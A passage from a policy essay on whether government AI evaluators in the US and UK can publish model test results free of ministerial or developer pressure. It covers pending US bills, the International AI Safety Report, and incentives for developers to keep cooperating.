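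A separate agency has the same powers, and no minister can call its head to apply pressure. But this developer has no contracts or policy favours to gain from the agency, so it refuses to let the agency test the agent before launch. The agency buys access on the day of the summit, finds the fault within a week and gives the company ten days to comment. It publishes its report on about day 37. It could issue an urgent warning earlier, but some customers might already have lost money.

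The protected unit does best in this case because it has both early access and control over release. If the law required the developer to provide the model, the separate agency could publish on the same day as the protected unit and would face less pressure.

### Bills and proposals

None of the current American proposals would create that protected unit, though the AI Security and Innovation Act comes closest. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the US centre's director "may" publish any evaluation he or she considers appropriate to release. To block a report, officials such as the National Cyber Director, who reportedly helped to stop the centre's reports in 2026, would have to persuade the director or get the commerce secretary to intervene. The secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no term of office or limits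 on dismissal.

The bill would also prohibit the centre from publishing information that a company supplied unless the company consented. It is unclear whether this covers test results from a model that the company lent. A cautious government lawyer might assume that it does. Developers of closed American models could then block reports about them, while the centre could freely publish on Chinese models that anyone can download. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that test results belong to the centre.

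Other clauses would give the centre more influence inside government by including its director in White House discussions of AI policy and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The secretary would report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staffing, but would not have to list its tests or say how many results it had withheld. Adding a register would therefore need only a small amendment.

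The committee disagreed mainly about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year and would expire after five years. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than even the proposed increases. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment. Transformer reported that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

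Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had suggested the same $100 million in their draft Great American AI Act. That draft would take the centre out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department. Private auditors would examine developers, and the centre would publish summaries of the auditors' pooled findings but have no duty to publish its own evaluations of particular models. The draft also contains the ban on releasing company information without consent. According to Transformer, the draft lost most of its chance of passing in this Congress because Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

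The two legislators then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted version. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the private auditors were independent of the AI industry. The act would create a public registry of developers rather than tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions the US centre. The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge without a Senate vote.

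The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. This would stop developers from avoiding harsh auditors by choosing their own. But voluntary industry fees would fund the system, so a developer that disliked its auditor might leave. The federation's earlier memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed a larger US centre with an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. The centre's director would warn the president directly, but the memo didn't propose a right to warn the public. Congress's auditors would review the centre after three years.

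The institute's leaders argued for a British statute in 2024, as did Cavanaugh and Camilleri in 2026, but their arguments are less detailed. A law that guaranteed only access would let the institute find more faults without letting it publish them.

| Proposal | Status | What it would do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Introduced on 18 June 2026; the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June; no floor vote on record since | Let the director publish evaluations, but require companies' consent for information they supplied |
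| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026; its sponsors later introduced parts of it separately | Require summaries of pooled audit findings |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July 2026; still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September | Require developers to publish redacted audits |
| Clearinghouse for AI auditors | Think-tank proposal of 28 September 2026 | Assign auditors neutrally |
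| British statute for the institute | No government bill | Not settled |

By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections. If the two introduced bills don't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

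### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already support one AI safety publication that they can't edit, the International AI Safety Report, which they agreed to at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD have nominated members to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. By contrast, government delegates approve the summaries of the United Nations climate panel's reports line by line.

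The UK institute provides the report's secretariat, so staff of a government evaluator help produce a text that their ministers can't change. The report makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less reason to fight over it. Governments also lose less by giving up control, because the writers mainly summarise existing research. The writers don't test unreleased models, so they have no access that a developer could withdraw. They also can't include results that an evaluator has kept secret.

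Governments could adapt the design by letting a few independent scientists with security clearance read everything an evaluator leaves unpublished. Each year the scientists would state how many adverse findings the evaluator had withheld and whether they accepted the reasons. Britain has a similar arrangement for surveillance. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, inspects secret files and writes an annual report, though the prime minister can remove passages before publication. The scientists would need the right to say publicly that ministers had cut their report.

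### Would developers stop cooperating?

If testing is voluntary, developers can refuse it, so an evaluator that publishes everything it finds may find much less. Suppose developers repair a share p of the faults they hear about privately, and a larger share q when they expect publication. If the models they withdraw from testing are no more faulty than the others, publication leads to more repairs as long as developers withdraw less than 1 − p/q of their models. If p were 50% and q were 80%, the evaluator could lose up to 37.5% of its tests before there were fewer repairs than under private reporting.

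Nobody has measured p or q for AI models. The limit would be lower if the developers with the worst models left first, which seems likely. But the formula counts only repairs, and publication also helps customers avoid faulty products and helps rivals check their own.

Experience in Britain is mildly reassuring. By December 2026 the UK institute had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, even though its August report on Mythos 5 was damaging. Developers might react differently if the law required publication, because they could no longer hope to settle a bad result in private.

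Governments can discourage developers from refusing tests. They could decline to buy models that their evaluator has not tested, or publish a list of developers that refuse. They could also compel access, as European law does. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give private auditors unredacted records at any time, so some American legislators already accept compulsion in principle. A British or American law that protected publication would be safer if it also guaranteed access, or at least if ministers had an access law ready in case developers withdrew.

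### Would anyone listen to an independent evaluator?

Ministers may not consult an evaluator that they can't control. It could publish a careful warning that nobody acts on, while an insider might have prevented the harm with a private conversation. Being inside government doesn't guarantee influence either. No federal official or developer has a legal duty to listen to the US centre, as Transformer noted.

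Requiring a written response to an evaluator's findings would help more than placing the evaluator close to the minister. The National Transportation Safety Board left the Transportation Department in 1975, but the transportation secretary must still reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it makes to the department. The secretary can reject the advice but has to explain why. An AI law could require the same of ministers, and of any developer that launches a model with a serious fault the evaluator has reported.

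Independence also lets unelected scientists hurt a company, or embarrass a government abroad, by publishing a wrong result. That risk is a good reason to publish margins of error, correct mistakes promptly and let companies comment. It is a weaker reason for a ministerial veto, because ministers can publicly dispute a report after publication.

A statute protecting publication would make it illegal to order a tester to suppress a report. Without one, a tester who refuses such an order is disobeying a lawful instruction. A government willing to break the law could still suppress a report, but the statute would give someone the standing to complain in public, as Michael Scholar did over the knife-crime figures in 2008.
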